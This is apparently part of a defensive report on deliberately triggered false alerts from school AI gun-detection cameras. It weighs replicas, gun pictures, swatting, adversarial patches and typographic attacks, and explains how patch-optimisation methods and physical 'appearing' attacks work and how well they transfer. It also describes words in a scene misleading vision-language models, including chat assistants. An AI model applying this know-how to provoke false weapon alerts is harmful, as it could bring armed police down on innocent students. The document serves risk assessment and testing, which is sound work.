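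The detectors that flagged the fewest imitations tended to miss more real weapons. One flagged 5.5 percent of the imitations but found only 43 percent of the real weapons. Another flagged 21 percent of the imitations and found 85.5 percent of the real weapons. These are old models tested on X-ray images, so the percentages don't apply to school cameras, but a district should expect a similar tradeoff between false alerts and missed weapons.

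### Why a picture of a gun is a different problem

Triggering a false alert with a photograph of a gun on a poster or T-shirt takes no more skill than using a toy gun. It raises a separate technical difficulty, because the software is in one sense correct to detect a gun.

A detector receives both a gun and a good photograph of a gun as flat arrangements of pixels. It correctly recognises the shape it was trained to find in a poster of a gun, but it has no information that the object is paper. More training on what guns look like won't help, and neither will a filter that searches for the strange patterns in adversarial patches, since an ordinary photograph contains none.

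Video gives some evidence of depth, because when a person turns, a solid pistol shows its other sides, while a picture only gets narrower. But at 16 pixels per foot, a pistol an inch and a quarter thick is less than two pixels wide when seen end-on, so at a distance the software has very little evidence to use. Requiring that a person be holding the object should rule out most posters, but whether it also rules out pictures on clothing and bags needs testing. A reviewer who watches the clip will usually do better than the software, because people notice the edge of a poster or a crease running through the gun.

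No published figure shows how often school gun detectors flag flat pictures. The nearest real-world evidence concerns faces. ID.me, a company that checks identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Some people wore masks or used deepfakes, and others presented images or videos of somebody else. The figure counts attempts the company noticed and doesn't measure how many succeeded, but the cases show that people with a motive will try a plain picture. Face checks can also require users to turn their heads, a safeguard that corridor cameras lack.

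### Misleading text and computed patches

Using misleading text takes a little more knowledge. In a typographic attack, someone places words in a scene so that a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, relies on the words instead of the object's appearance. An ordinary object detector doesn't process text, so the attack matters only if the vendor's system includes a vision-language model, which a district can find out by asking the vendor.

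Computed patches take the most skill to make. The attacker has to calculate a pattern against some model, then hope that it also works on the vendor's model and still works after being printed and filmed by a security camera. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, list the obstacles: printing loses fine detail, the light changes, bodies bend and move, and several cameras may see the same person from different angles. In their framework, an attacker facing a detector wants to avoid being recognised as a human. Someone seeking a false weapon alert has a more specific task, since the software must report a gun. Guesmi and colleagues call this a targeted attack, unlike an untargeted one, where any error counts.

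Criminals also seem to prefer simple methods when they work. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing the changes.

The methods differ in whom they can fool as well as in the skill they require. A replica or a photograph of a gun can mislead both a reviewer and the software, but a reviewer would recognize a printed pattern or a sign with words on it for what it is. The crudest methods can therefore get furthest through the alert process. Patterns and signs are better suited to tiring reviewers with repeated false alerts, or to sites where the software alerts the police without human review.

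### Whether a telephone call makes all this unnecessary

Anyone who wants to send armed police to a school can already phone in a false report of a gunman. This is called swatting, and it is a serious objection to worrying about stickers. It takes hardly any skill. In May 2026, deputies in Louisiana arrested a 13-year-old over a swatting incident at a school (*Juvenile Arrested Following "SWATTING" Incident at Bossier School*, Bossier Press-Tribune, 2026). Online groups also sell swatting, offering a "school closure" for a fee that can average $50 to $75, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026).

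School swatting is common, but nobody has a reliable national count. The Educator's School Safety Network, a non-profit that relies on media reports, found 446 incidents in the 2022–23 school year and 124 in 2024–25. Its figure for 2023–24 was 158, according to *Federal Swatting Guidance Says Treat Every Threat as Credible* (Florence, 2026). The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports more than 850 verified calls for 2023–24, over five times as many. The K-12 School Shooting Database counted about 728 incidents in 2023, including 210 in March, according to K-12 Dive. One wave of calls can reach dozens of schools, and newspapers may not cover each one, which probably explains part of the difference.

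Sources also disagree on whether swatting is rising or falling. The network's figures fell by 72 percent in two years, but Omnilert, an interested party, says that school swatting rose in 2025, according to Security Sales & Integration's *School Shootings Down 30% Last Year* (2026). In the Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey of emergency call centres, 641 of 766 respondents had handled at least one swatting incident of some kind within a year. The survey was voluntary, and centres that had handled swatting may have been more likely to respond.

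Schools still receive threatening calls. Threats reached eight school districts in Burlington County, New Jersey, on a single day in April, according to *School Swatting Surge Drains N.J. Police Resources Statewide*. Several schools around Atlanta locked down after telephone threats in November, according to WSB-TV's *'It's just scary'* (2026).

The objection holds for someone who only wants to empty a school. That person can phone in a hoax threat from another country and, unlike someone carrying a replica, never appear on the school's cameras. A district with no procedure for hoax calls should write one before it spends money on defending against adversarial stickers.

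The objection is weaker for the other aims, because people receiving an alert have fewer ways to spot a hoax than people receiving a call. The FBI's signs of a hoax call include an internet telephone number, a caller who can't answer detailed questions, mispronounced local names and a voice that seems to be reading a script. A camera alert has no caller to question, and it comes from a system the district bought, with the right building and a time attached. Another of the FBI's signs, that nobody else has reported the emergency, still applies, but it counts for less because gun detection is supposed to raise the alarm before anyone else does.

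The alert also includes an image, which makes the report more convincing than any caller could if the object is a replica gun. If the object is a printed pattern, a reviewer can see from the image that there is no gun, whereas a dispatcher can't check a caller's claim this way. In both cases, an alert that has passed through software and a monitoring centre looks verified to whoever receives it next, even if the reviewers looked at it for only a few seconds.

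A camera alert also directs police to a particular person, whereas a hoax call usually sends them to a building, where they may find nobody to suspect. Even hoax calls are dangerous. Riedman told K-12 Dive that officers had accidentally fired their weapons inside schools during swatting responses in spring 2023. Taki Allen didn't know that anything he was holding had set off an alarm, and a student would be in the same position if somebody else had put a trigger on their bag. The student couldn't explain to the officers why they had been sent, and might reach for the bag to show them.

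Finally, a telephone call can't wear out the vendor's reviewers or discredit the detection software. Someone with either aim has no easy substitute for inducing a false alert.

### A worked risk table

A hypothetical district has 12 schools. Its vendor's staff review every detection, and the district's safety office must then approve the alert before anyone calls the police. The vendor has confirmed that it uses no vision-language model.

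The national swatting counts allow a rough estimate of likelihood. If the United States has about 100,000 public schools and each incident affects one of them, this district's chance of at least one hoax call over a five-year contract is about 7 percent at 124 incidents a year and about 40 percent at 850. In the table, "medium" likelihood means a 5 to 50 percent chance that someone tries the method within five years, and "low" means a chance below 5 percent. Consequence is the worst result the district could reasonably expect. The ratings for induced alerts are judgements because there are no recorded cases to count.

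| Means | Likelihood | Consequence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike, carried knowingly | Medium: needs no skill, and students already bring toys and props to school | Severe: armed police confront the carrier | Strong that such objects cause alerts (Robinson, Lawton Chiles); none of deliberate use |
| Look-alike or print, planted on someone unaware | Low: needs a grudge and some planning | Severe: police confront someone who can't explain the alert | Moderate: Kenwood shows the outcome, but by accident |
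| Plain picture of a gun | Medium: costs almost nothing | Moderate: a lockdown, if reviewers judge a still frame in haste | Weak: a flat shadow at Brazoswood, and pictures held up to face checks |
| Misleading text | Low: no model in this chain reads text | Minor: a reviewer sees the words | Weak for gun detection |
| Computed patch | Low: needs skill, and transfer to an unknown model | Minor for one alert, moderate if repeated | Good on other targets, such as stop signs; none on school gun detectors |
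| Hoax telephone call, for comparison | Medium: 7 to 40 percent on the counts above | Severe | Strong: frequent and well documented |

These ratings depend on the two human checks. Suppose the detector flags a replica on 60 percent of passes, the vendor's reviewers forward half of those alerts, and the safety office approves 40 percent of what it receives. The chance of a police call is then 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 12 percent per pass. If the corresponding figures for a patch are 5, 2 and 40 percent, its chance is 0.04 percent, so the replica is 300 times as likely to bring the police. If the district switched to automatic escalation, which skips both checks, the chances would rise to 60 percent for the replica and 5 percent for the patch.

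These percentages are invented, and a district would have to replace them with its own. It should measure each stage only on images that got past the previous stage, because an image that fooled the first reviewer will probably fool the second.

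## How printed patterns and words mislead image recognisers

The risk table lists a computed patch as an unlikely cause of a false alert, because its maker would have to fool a model they had never seen, through a camera they didn't control. Published experiments give some idea of how hard that is. Nearly all involve everyday objects, most often stop signs, and most test ways to hide an object from the software instead of making one appear.

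### How the search for a pattern works

An image classifier, the simplest kind of recogniser, takes a whole picture and assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. A researcher with access to the model's internal workings can use a computer to design a sticker that the classifier labels "stop sign". For each pixel of the sticker, the computer calculates whether a little more red, green or blue would raise the probability of "stop sign". It adjusts all the pixels slightly, recalculates, and repeats this many times. The finished sticker may look nothing like a stop sign to a person.

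A pattern computed for a single photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by averaging over many simulated views, a method they called expectation over transformation. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a version of it to make a patch that could go into any scene. In general form, their search looks for the patch p that maximises

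E[ log P(y | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

For the stop-sign sticker, the terms have these meanings:

- **p** is the sticker itself, a grid of coloured pixels, and the only thing the search changes.
- **x** is a background photograph, picked at random from a large collection, so that the sticker doesn't depend on one particular wall.
- **l** is the place in the photograph where the sticker goes.
- **t** is a simulated change of view. Shrinking the sticker imitates distance, tilting it imitates an angle, and darkening it imitates poor light.
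- **A** is the operation that applies the change t and pastes the sticker at l, which produces the picture that the classifier receives.
- **y** is the chosen label, "stop sign", and **P** is the probability that the classifier gives it for that picture.
- **E** is the average over many random choices of x, l and t.

The logarithm makes the search favour steady results over erratic ones. Suppose an erratic sticker gets probabilities of 90, 90 and 1 percent in three simulated views, while a steady one gets 50 percent in all three. The erratic sticker has the higher ordinary average, at 60 percent against 50, but the search ranks the steady one higher because its average logarithm is greater (−0.69 against −1.61).

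The average covers only the conditions that the researchers simulated. Athalye and colleagues found that they generally had to alter the object more to cover a wider range of views. Brown and colleagues set no limit on how conspicuous their patch could be.

Printing adds further constraints. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because a pixelated pattern lost its effect as the camera moved away.

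### The turtle and the toaster

In the best-known demonstration involving a gun label, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern computed to mislead image classifiers. They photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception v3, a standard classifier, labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in two. It correctly labelled a turtle without the pattern every time. The researchers also patterned a baseball to be labelled "espresso", and the classifier gave it that label in 59 of 100 photographs.

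The turtle is weaker evidence about gun detectors than it sounds. The researchers chose the label "rifle" at random, and they had full access to the classifier. A classifier also has to assign a label to every picture, even one with nothing of interest in it. In simulation, the method's average success rate was 83.4 percent across 200 pairings of an object with a target label, but a long tail of pairings did much worse.

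Brown and colleagues made the first adversarial patch in the same year. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the image a banana with 97 percent confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, it labelled the image a toaster with 99 percent confidence. They had computed the sticker against five classifiers at once, including VGG16.

The researchers also tried the sticker on a phone app it wasn't designed for. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the image. They suspected this was partly because they hadn't adjusted the colours for printing.

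As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted a picture of a real toaster into the test images, and it worked far less well than the computed patches. They attributed their patch's success to classifiers being trained on pictures with one correct label each, which teaches the model to pick out the most prominent object. A classifier has to choose between the toaster picture and a banana in the same image, but a detector can report both, so this result does not show that a plain picture of a gun is a weak trigger for a gun detector.

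### Why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier

An object detector's choice of label matters only if it also detects an object. YOLO v2, the detector that Eykholt and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and considers five boxes in each cell, for a total of 1,805. It gives each box a confidence that the box contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The score multiplies the two, as in the earlier example of the phone, so a sticker with a high stop-sign probability still produces no detection if the box confidence is close to zero.

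The sticker also has to keep working as it moves around the image. When the camera pans, the sticker passes from one grid cell to the next, and different parts of the model process it. In the researchers' early attempts, a pattern that worked in one position failed when they moved the object elsewhere in the picture. The sticker's apparent size also changes more than it would in a classifier's input, which people usually crop around the object. Detectors can also use the object's surroundings.

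Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, tested the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes about 20,000 regions where an object might be and then classifies them. The detector still recognised the other objects in the scene. Brown and colleagues had predicted that a detector would report a toaster where the patch was and leave the rest of the image alone, but Liu and colleagues took the result as a failure of the patch. The detectors in their main experiments could recognise only 20 kinds of object, which did not include toasters. If the toaster test used one of these detectors, it could not have reported a toaster.

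Liu and colleagues then designed patches for detectors that attacked both the position of the box and its label. A 20-by-20-pixel patch in the corner of an image made Faster R-CNN report a television there with near certainty and miss everything else in the picture. The effect was much stronger than that of the toaster patch, but the researchers inserted the patch directly into the image files, so they did not test it against the effects of printing, camera lenses or changes in light.

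Making an object appear should, in one respect, be easier than hiding one. To hide a stop sign, a pattern has to keep the score of every box that might contain the sign below the detection threshold, while a pattern that creates a false stop sign has to raise only one box's score above it.

### False stop signs on a wall and a cupboard

Most of Eykholt and colleagues' paper is about hiding real stop signs from a detector, but they also tried what they call a creation attack, in which harmless-looking stickers cause the detector to report stop signs that don't exist.

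Their search first raised the model's confidence that a box contained some object. Once that confidence passed 0.2, the search focused on raising the probability that the object was a stop sign. The researchers stuck several printed copies of the result on an office wall and a cupboard, filmed them from within 10 feet and ran the videos through YOLO v2. The model detected stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of the frames, depending on the video. In one sample frame, it marked four stickers as stop signs.

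The researchers called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding signs. The attack was more sensitive to sticker size, surroundings and camera movement, presumably because they had simulated fewer conditions. They don't report trying the stickers outdoors or on a second detector.

The researchers also used a lenient threshold, keeping any box that scored above 0.1, although they give YOLO v2's default as 0.25. For example, a box with a confidence of 0.21 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 scores 0.105, so it would have counted in their test but not at the default setting. They don't report how many of the false stop signs would have passed a stricter threshold.

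Whether 25 percent of frames is a lot depends on the alert rule and how long the sticker stays in view. For example, a rule might require three detections in a row from software that examines two frames a second. If frames were independent, a sticker that succeeded in 25 percent of them would meet this rule in any given three consecutive frames about 1.6 percent of the time. Over a minute, it would have about a three in four chance of triggering at least one alert. These figures are only a rough guide, but a sticker on a wall gets far more chances than a bag carried past, unless the rule also requires a person to be holding the object.

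Eykholt and colleagues made a similar point about cars. They wrote that they had tested only the detector, and that a real system would generally act on a majority of its predictions rather than on a few frames. They left open whether such an attack could succeed against a complete system.

### A poster that works from further away

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, made the idea work well beyond 10 feet. They called it an appearing attack, the term used for such attacks in the rest of this report. One difficulty is that a distant poster takes up only a few pixels of the camera's image, while a near one shows detail in its centre. The team therefore computed two patterns, one nested inside the other. The whole poster worked at long range and its centre at short range.

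The researchers printed the result as a poster 60 centimetres square, filmed it with two ordinary phones and ran the footage through YOLO v3, the detector they had used to compute it. On a cloudy day, the poster made YOLO v3 detect a nonexistent stop sign in over 98 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. At 10 to 15 metres, it still did so in over 70 percent of frames at angles up to 45 degrees. In sunshine, the poster also worked well up to 15 metres, but its success rate fell quickly beyond that, which the researchers put down to reflections.

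The researchers then put the poster on a stick at the roadside and drove past it at 6 and 30 kilometres an hour, filming with a phone from inside the car. The recogniser falsely detected a stop sign in 63 to 81 percent of the frames. They analysed the video afterwards, so the test did not involve a car braking in response to the poster.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 92.4%", at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. That figure matches the result of an indoor test of hiding a real stop sign, with the camera facing the sign throughout. The corresponding outdoor figure was 53 percent. The 92.4 percent figure is therefore not the success rate for the false stop signs, or the chance that a poster will make a recogniser report an object that isn't there.

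These distances don't apply directly to a security camera, because phones usually have a narrower field of view and so record more detail at the same distance. With the 1,920-pixel image and 90-degree lens in the earlier example, a 60-centimetre poster would be about 58 pixels wide at 10 metres and 23 pixels wide at 25 metres. A pattern the size of a sheet of office paper would be about a third as wide.

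### Logos that detectors take for traffic signs

Most people would find the posters and stickers described so far odd. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, tried to make objects that looked ordinary. They started with an image generator that another group had trained to invent company logos. They adjusted the generator's input, a list of random numbers, rather than the pixels, until it produced a logo that a traffic-sign detector mistook for a sign. A penalty kept those numbers close to the range used in training, because the logos began to look unnatural outside that range.

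The researchers attacked three detectors. Within 2,000 steps, the search found a working logo in 67 percent of attempts against one, 76 percent against another and 5 percent against the third, SSD MobileNet, which was also the worst of the three at recognising real signs. The 5 percent figure is weak evidence that SSD MobileNet is robust, because the researchers had trouble running the search through its image-resizing step and an attacker could keep trying.

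For the physical test, they printed nine logos on ordinary office paper, 20 centimetres square, and photographed each from six positions. The three logos for the Inception v2 detector fooled it from every position, with a confidence of at least 90 percent. The three for SSD MobileNet fooled it in only 8 of 18 photographs. Two ordinary logos from the same generator caused no false detections from any position. This control group is small, but it suggests that the detectors didn't simply mistake any printed logo for a sign.

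Kotuliak and colleagues argue that a noticeable patch would be easy to identify and trace to whoever put it up, while a logo would blend into the scenery. A reviewer who saw a computed logo on a rucksack might therefore not understand what set off the alert, but would have no reason to think the logo was a gun.

### Printing and unseen models

All the high success rates above come from attacks on the same detector that the researchers used to compute the pattern. Someone attacking a commercial product wouldn't have its detector, so they would have to compute the pattern on another one and rely on it transferring. The table shows how well the researchers' patterns worked on detectors other than the ones used to compute them.

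| Pattern | Aim | Success on unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | Hide the sign | 85.9% of frames indoors, 40.2% outdoors |
| Stickers on a stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | Hide the sign | 58.9% of frames indoors, 18.9% outdoors |
| 60 cm poster (Zhao and colleagues) | False stop sign | 0 to 51.8% of frames indoors, 8.4 to 56.2% outdoors |
| Computed logos, before printing (Kotuliak and colleagues) | False traffic sign | 16.8 to 64.4% of logos |

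Attacks do transfer between detectors, but erratically. The same poster could fool one unseen detector in about half of the frames and another in none. Kotuliak and colleagues got their best result between two detectors that shared much of their design, and all three of their detectors were trained on the same traffic-sign dataset. A detector trained on a vendor's own staged or customer footage has less in common with any model an attacker could download, which ought to reduce transfer, though none of these experiments measured by how much.

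More recent work has improved the methods without removing the uncertainty. Three papers from 2026 all study hiding attacks.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* why a pattern that attacks only one part of a detector often fails. If the pattern lowers only the confidence in the label "person", the detector may still place the box accurately, and the final step, which merges overlapping boxes, can recover the detection. Their method attacks the label confidence, the box placement and the merging step together. They also report that existing transferable patches are often unstable when real-world conditions change.

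The pattern that works best in simulation may not work best when printed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from a detector for aerial images. In digital tests, strips laid around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was there by 85.5 percent on average. When the researchers printed the patterns and filmed them, a large patch on the roof worked better because it stayed in clear view. Simulating fog and other weather while generating the patterns did not reliably help. Woo and Lee also cite earlier work showing that differences in how cameras process images can strongly affect whether a patch works.

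*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not need access to the model's internal workings. A program submits an image, uses the returned scores to adjust the patch, and repeats the process. In digital tests, it suppressed the main object in 77.5 percent of images for YOLOv5, 89.7 percent for Faster R-CNN and 59.1 percent for YOLOS, which uses a newer design called a transformer. In one example from a small trial with printed patches, the detector's label changed from bicycle, with a score of 0.95, to motorbike, with a score of 0.36, which many alert thresholds would reject.

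The paper gives inconsistent medians for the number of queries that takes on YOLOv5, 49 in one passage and 1,079 in another. Either number would be easy for someone with a copy of the software, but not for a student in a corridor, who sees no scores.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also criticise researchers for sometimes reporting success averaged over simulated views, which can differ from success on the plain image that a camera delivers. For their own results, they counted only success on the plain image.

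Results from attacks that hide an object can't simply be applied to attacks that make a detector report an object that isn't there, because raising the detection threshold makes the first kind easier and the second harder. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, tested a version of Faster R-CNN with a default threshold of 80 percent, so their patterns only had to push a real stop sign's score below that to hide it.

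Zhao and colleagues saw what may be the same effect in Mask R-CNN, a detector related to Faster R-CNN. Outdoors, their hiding pattern transferred to it in only 9 percent of frames, but their false stop sign transferred in 56.2 percent. They suggested that the model had learned to be very sensitive to stop signs, which made real ones hard to hide and false ones easy to create. If they are right, a vendor that aggressively tunes its software to avoid missing guns may be making it more susceptible to a pattern that imitates one.

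### Words that override the picture

Typographic attacks use printed words, with no need for a computed pattern, and they work because of how vision-language models learn. CLIP, an influential early example, learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. It turns each image and each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and training moved the lists for matching pairs closer together. To label a photograph, a program compares the photograph's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", then picks the phrase with the closest list.

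A word visible in the photograph also affects the image's list. If someone sticks a note with the word "taxi" beside a clock, the list can be closer to "taxi" than to "clock".

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it. Nine people took the pictures on different phones, indoors and outdoors. The collection covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, the researchers made a copy of each picture with the writing covered in the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object and the word.

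Across 99 vision-language models of the CLIP type, the notes reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Some later papers write this as "26%", which could be misread as a relative fall. The effect varied enormously between models, both in this group and in a separate group of larger assistants that can hold a conversation about an image.

| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
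|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Larger assistants usually resisted better, but the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion-parameter version. Training data also mattered. Versions of one CLIP design trained on different image collections scored from about 68 to 92 percent on the pictures with words. Newer models have since replaced these assistants. A buyer therefore needs to know exactly which model a vendor uses, and a general assurance about "AI verification" is not enough.

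Making the models choose between two answers, one of them the misleading word, probably makes them seem easier to mislead than an open question would. But a program that prompts a model to decide whether an object is a gun or a phone gives it the same kind of choice.

*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026) describes a prototype that uses a vision-language model to check weapon detections. An object detector searches for guns, knives and blunt weapons. When it finds one, the vision-language model examines selected frames from before, during and after the detection. The model screens out scenes that don't look suspicious, then writes a report on the rest, and the system rates the threat from low to critical. The researchers measured the detector's accuracy but didn't test the whole system against misleading words.

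When a vision-language model checks a detector's weapon reports, words alone can't start an alert, because the model receives only images that the detector has already flagged. A misleading label could still affect the check. It might cause the model to confirm a harmless object as a weapon or to dismiss a real weapon, which would be much worse. Adding the model may well reduce false alerts from ordinary objects such as phones and umbrellas, but it also gives text in the scene an influence it didn't have before.

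Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested a similar division of labour in a simulated household robot. A detector drew boxes around objects and labelled them, and CLIP could overrule the labels. They placed stickers in the rooms printed with the name of the object the robot had to fetch. In 59 trials where they could attribute a failure to the stickers, the attack succeeded 67.8 percent of the time, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object. The error stayed in the robot's map of the room even after the sticker was out of view.

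The researchers got this result only after modifying the robot to use CLIP. By their account, its original detector was not susceptible to words, so the stickers would have had no effect on it. The 59 trials also came from a set of 1,199, most of which the researchers set aside because the robot often failed without any attack. The 67.8 percent rate applies to a vulnerable design under selected conditions and doesn't predict the rate for other systems.

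Distance and image quality affect which words a model can read. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 images that each overlaid two phrases, one in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read the shaded phrase correctly 96 percent of the time. Six recent models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families almost never did, although most read the outlined phrase nearly as well as people. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished, and both people and models could read the shaded phrase.

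This test covered only reading, not object identification, but it suggests that a reviewer and a model may read different text in the same picture. The text that influences a model may also change as a person walks towards the camera, so one photograph at one distance is a poor test.

### From stop signs to guns

These experiments involved stop signs, logos, cars, pedestrians and household objects, and nearly always used models that anyone can download. None attacked a gun detector. They showed that a printed pattern can cause several kinds of detector to report an object that isn't there, and that a pattern made using one detector sometimes works on another. It hasn't been shown that this works on the software that schools buy, or that a resulting detection would get through an alert rule and a human reviewer.

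It is probably harder to make a detector falsely report a gun than a stop sign. A stop sign is a flat print with a standard shape, standard lettering and a bright colour, so a poster can reproduce everything a detector has learned to associate with it. A handgun is small, dark and three-dimensional, it looks different from every side, and in most training images it is presumably in somebody's hand. A sticker would have to imitate enough of these features to trigger the detector. If the software also checks for a body and tracks the object over time, the sticker would have to pass those checks too. As a print copies a gun's outline more closely, it becomes more like an ordinary picture of a gun, which can be made without computing an adversarial pattern.

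However, the shadow at Brazoswood shows that a flat shape can pass for a rifle even when nobody designed it to. An attacker could also try many patterns and would need only one to work, although they might be unable to tell which one had.

The low rating for computed patches still looks reasonable, mainly because the attacker can't see the detector's scores and a reviewer can see the sticker. But the rating rests on argument rather than measurement. The earlier worked example supposed that a patch would fool the detector on 5 percent of passes. The published experiments don't show whether the true figure for a particular school's system is closer to zero or to the 56 percent that Zhao and colleagues' poster reached on a detector that wasn't used to design it.

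## How to test a deployed system for false alerts caused on purpose

Published attacks don't show how often a toy, a poster or a computed pattern would set off a particular district's cameras, so the district has to test its own. The first step is to measure how often the system raises false alerts when nobody is trying to cause one. One alert during a trial means little if the camera already flags an umbrella twice a week, but if the camera has raised no alerts for a year, the alert almost certainly came from whatever the tester was carrying.

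### Why benchmark precision doesn't carry over to a school

Researchers usually report precision on a fixed set of test images. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a weapon detector that reached 94.3 percent precision and 90.2 percent recall on 2,191 images not used in training. Only 444 of those images had no weapon, so about 80 percent of the test set showed one, while real school footage almost never does.

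If each image counts as a single decision, the detector finds about 1,576 of the 1,747 weapons, and a precision of 94.3 percent implies about 95 false positives. If all 95 fell on the 444 weapon-free images, the detector would have flagged 21 percent of them. The true share is probably lower, because some errors will have been on images that also showed a weapon. Many of the weapon-free images were presumably also hard, since the researchers deliberately included photographs of phones, wallets, cards and banknotes. Still, a precision of 94.3 percent doesn't rule out an error rate far too high for live video.

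Now suppose a far better detector wrongly flags one weapon-free frame in 1,000 and finds 90 percent of weapons. If one frame in a million shows a weapon, a million frames will produce, on average, 0.9 correct detections and 1,000 false ones. Precision is then about 0.09 percent. These figures are invented, but any detector's precision falls as weapons become rarer.

Dumitru and Spînu's system raises an alarm only when the weapon score is above 0.7 and several frames confirm the detection, which should remove many errors. But the 94.3 percent comes from still images, so it doesn't include the benefit of confirmation.

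Benchmarks can also leave out the scenes that a school camera films most. Yellapragada and colleagues discarded 650 images from one collection because they showed neither a person nor a handgun. That is reasonable when comparing how well detectors find guns, but a school's cameras film empty corridors every night. Nearly all the gun-free images that the researchers kept came from only three cameras.

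Detectors with similar overall accuracy can have very different false positive rates on images that contain no target. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) compares models that search woodland images for whatever the user names in words. In scenes with no people, GLIP falsely detected about 21 people per image at a threshold of 0.25, with at least one in every image. An adapted version of another model, OWLv2, had a low false positive rate, a difference that a buyer could easily miss by comparing only the models' overall accuracy.

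### Turning alert counts into rates

A more useful measure for a school is the number of false alerts per camera per day. Even at one false alert per camera every 1,000 days, a district with 9,500 cameras would get 9.5 false alerts a day, or about 1,700 in a 180-day school year.

Baltimore County, which has that many cameras, may have roughly this rate. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since the district bought Omnilert in 2023. All the district's schools have had the system since spring 2024, according to Baltimore County Public Schools. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, and the cameras ran for about 580 days before the inspector general reported, staff received one alert for every 600 to 2,800 camera-days (one camera running for one day is one camera-day). Using the district's own figure of over 7,000 cameras would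 shorten those intervals by up to a quarter.

Omnilert's monitoring removed 96 percent of flagged objects, so if the figures cover the same period, the software flagged 25 times as many objects as the district saw, or one per camera every 24 to 110 days. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts required police, which is fewer than 20 out of 2,000 or 90 out of 9,000.

A district can replace such guesses with exact counts from its own logs. Baltimore County appears to have had such counts in 2024. WYPR (2024), a Baltimore public radio station, reported that school board member Maggie Domanowski asked for evidence of what the cameras had found. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the system mainly served as a deterrent, but offered to share a report on the number of false alarms, such as those from water guns. That report would have been a good start on a baseline.

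Vendors' counts are often hard to turn into a rate. ZeroEyes told the science magazine Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). Because the total combines real guns with fakes, readers can't tell how many real guns the company found or how many of its alerts were false. The trade magazine Campus Safety put the false positives of some systems at 0.005 percent of alerts and equated this with one person in 2,000. But one in 2,000 is 0.05 percent, ten times as much, and a share of alerts can't be converted directly into a share of people. If 1,000 students each passed ten cameras a day, one false positive in 2,000 passes would mean five a day.

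A pilot of Bosch's gun detection at a school produced more useful numbers because the presenters gave a count for each stage. MidChes' *IVA Pro in Action* (2025) summarises their talk. People walked past the cameras about 92,000 times. The software on the cameras sent about 270 clips to a second AI check in the cloud, which confirmed six: five test weapons and one false positive. The cameras made about one false call in 350 passes, and the two checks together made one in 92,000. The cloud check raised precision from about 2 percent to 83 percent.

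However, with only one error observed, the true rate after both checks could be as high as one in 19,000 passes, at 95 percent confidence. The summary also doesn't include how many times testers carried weapons past the cameras, so readers can't tell whether the second check rejected any real detections along with the false ones.

False alert rates also change as a vendor adjusts a system to its site. In 2019, Athena Security's co-founder said that a new installation might flag two or three false positives per camera per day for staff to check (Warner, 2019, *A.I. security cameras are the latest high-tech attempt to combat mass shooters*). At that rate, 9,500 cameras would produce at least 19,000 a day. The figure is old and comes from one company, but it is a good reason to measure the baseline after the vendor finishes tuning and again after each major software update. Omnilert calls for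 periodic performance reviews and says that false positives remain possible, most often in crowds or when something partly hides an object.

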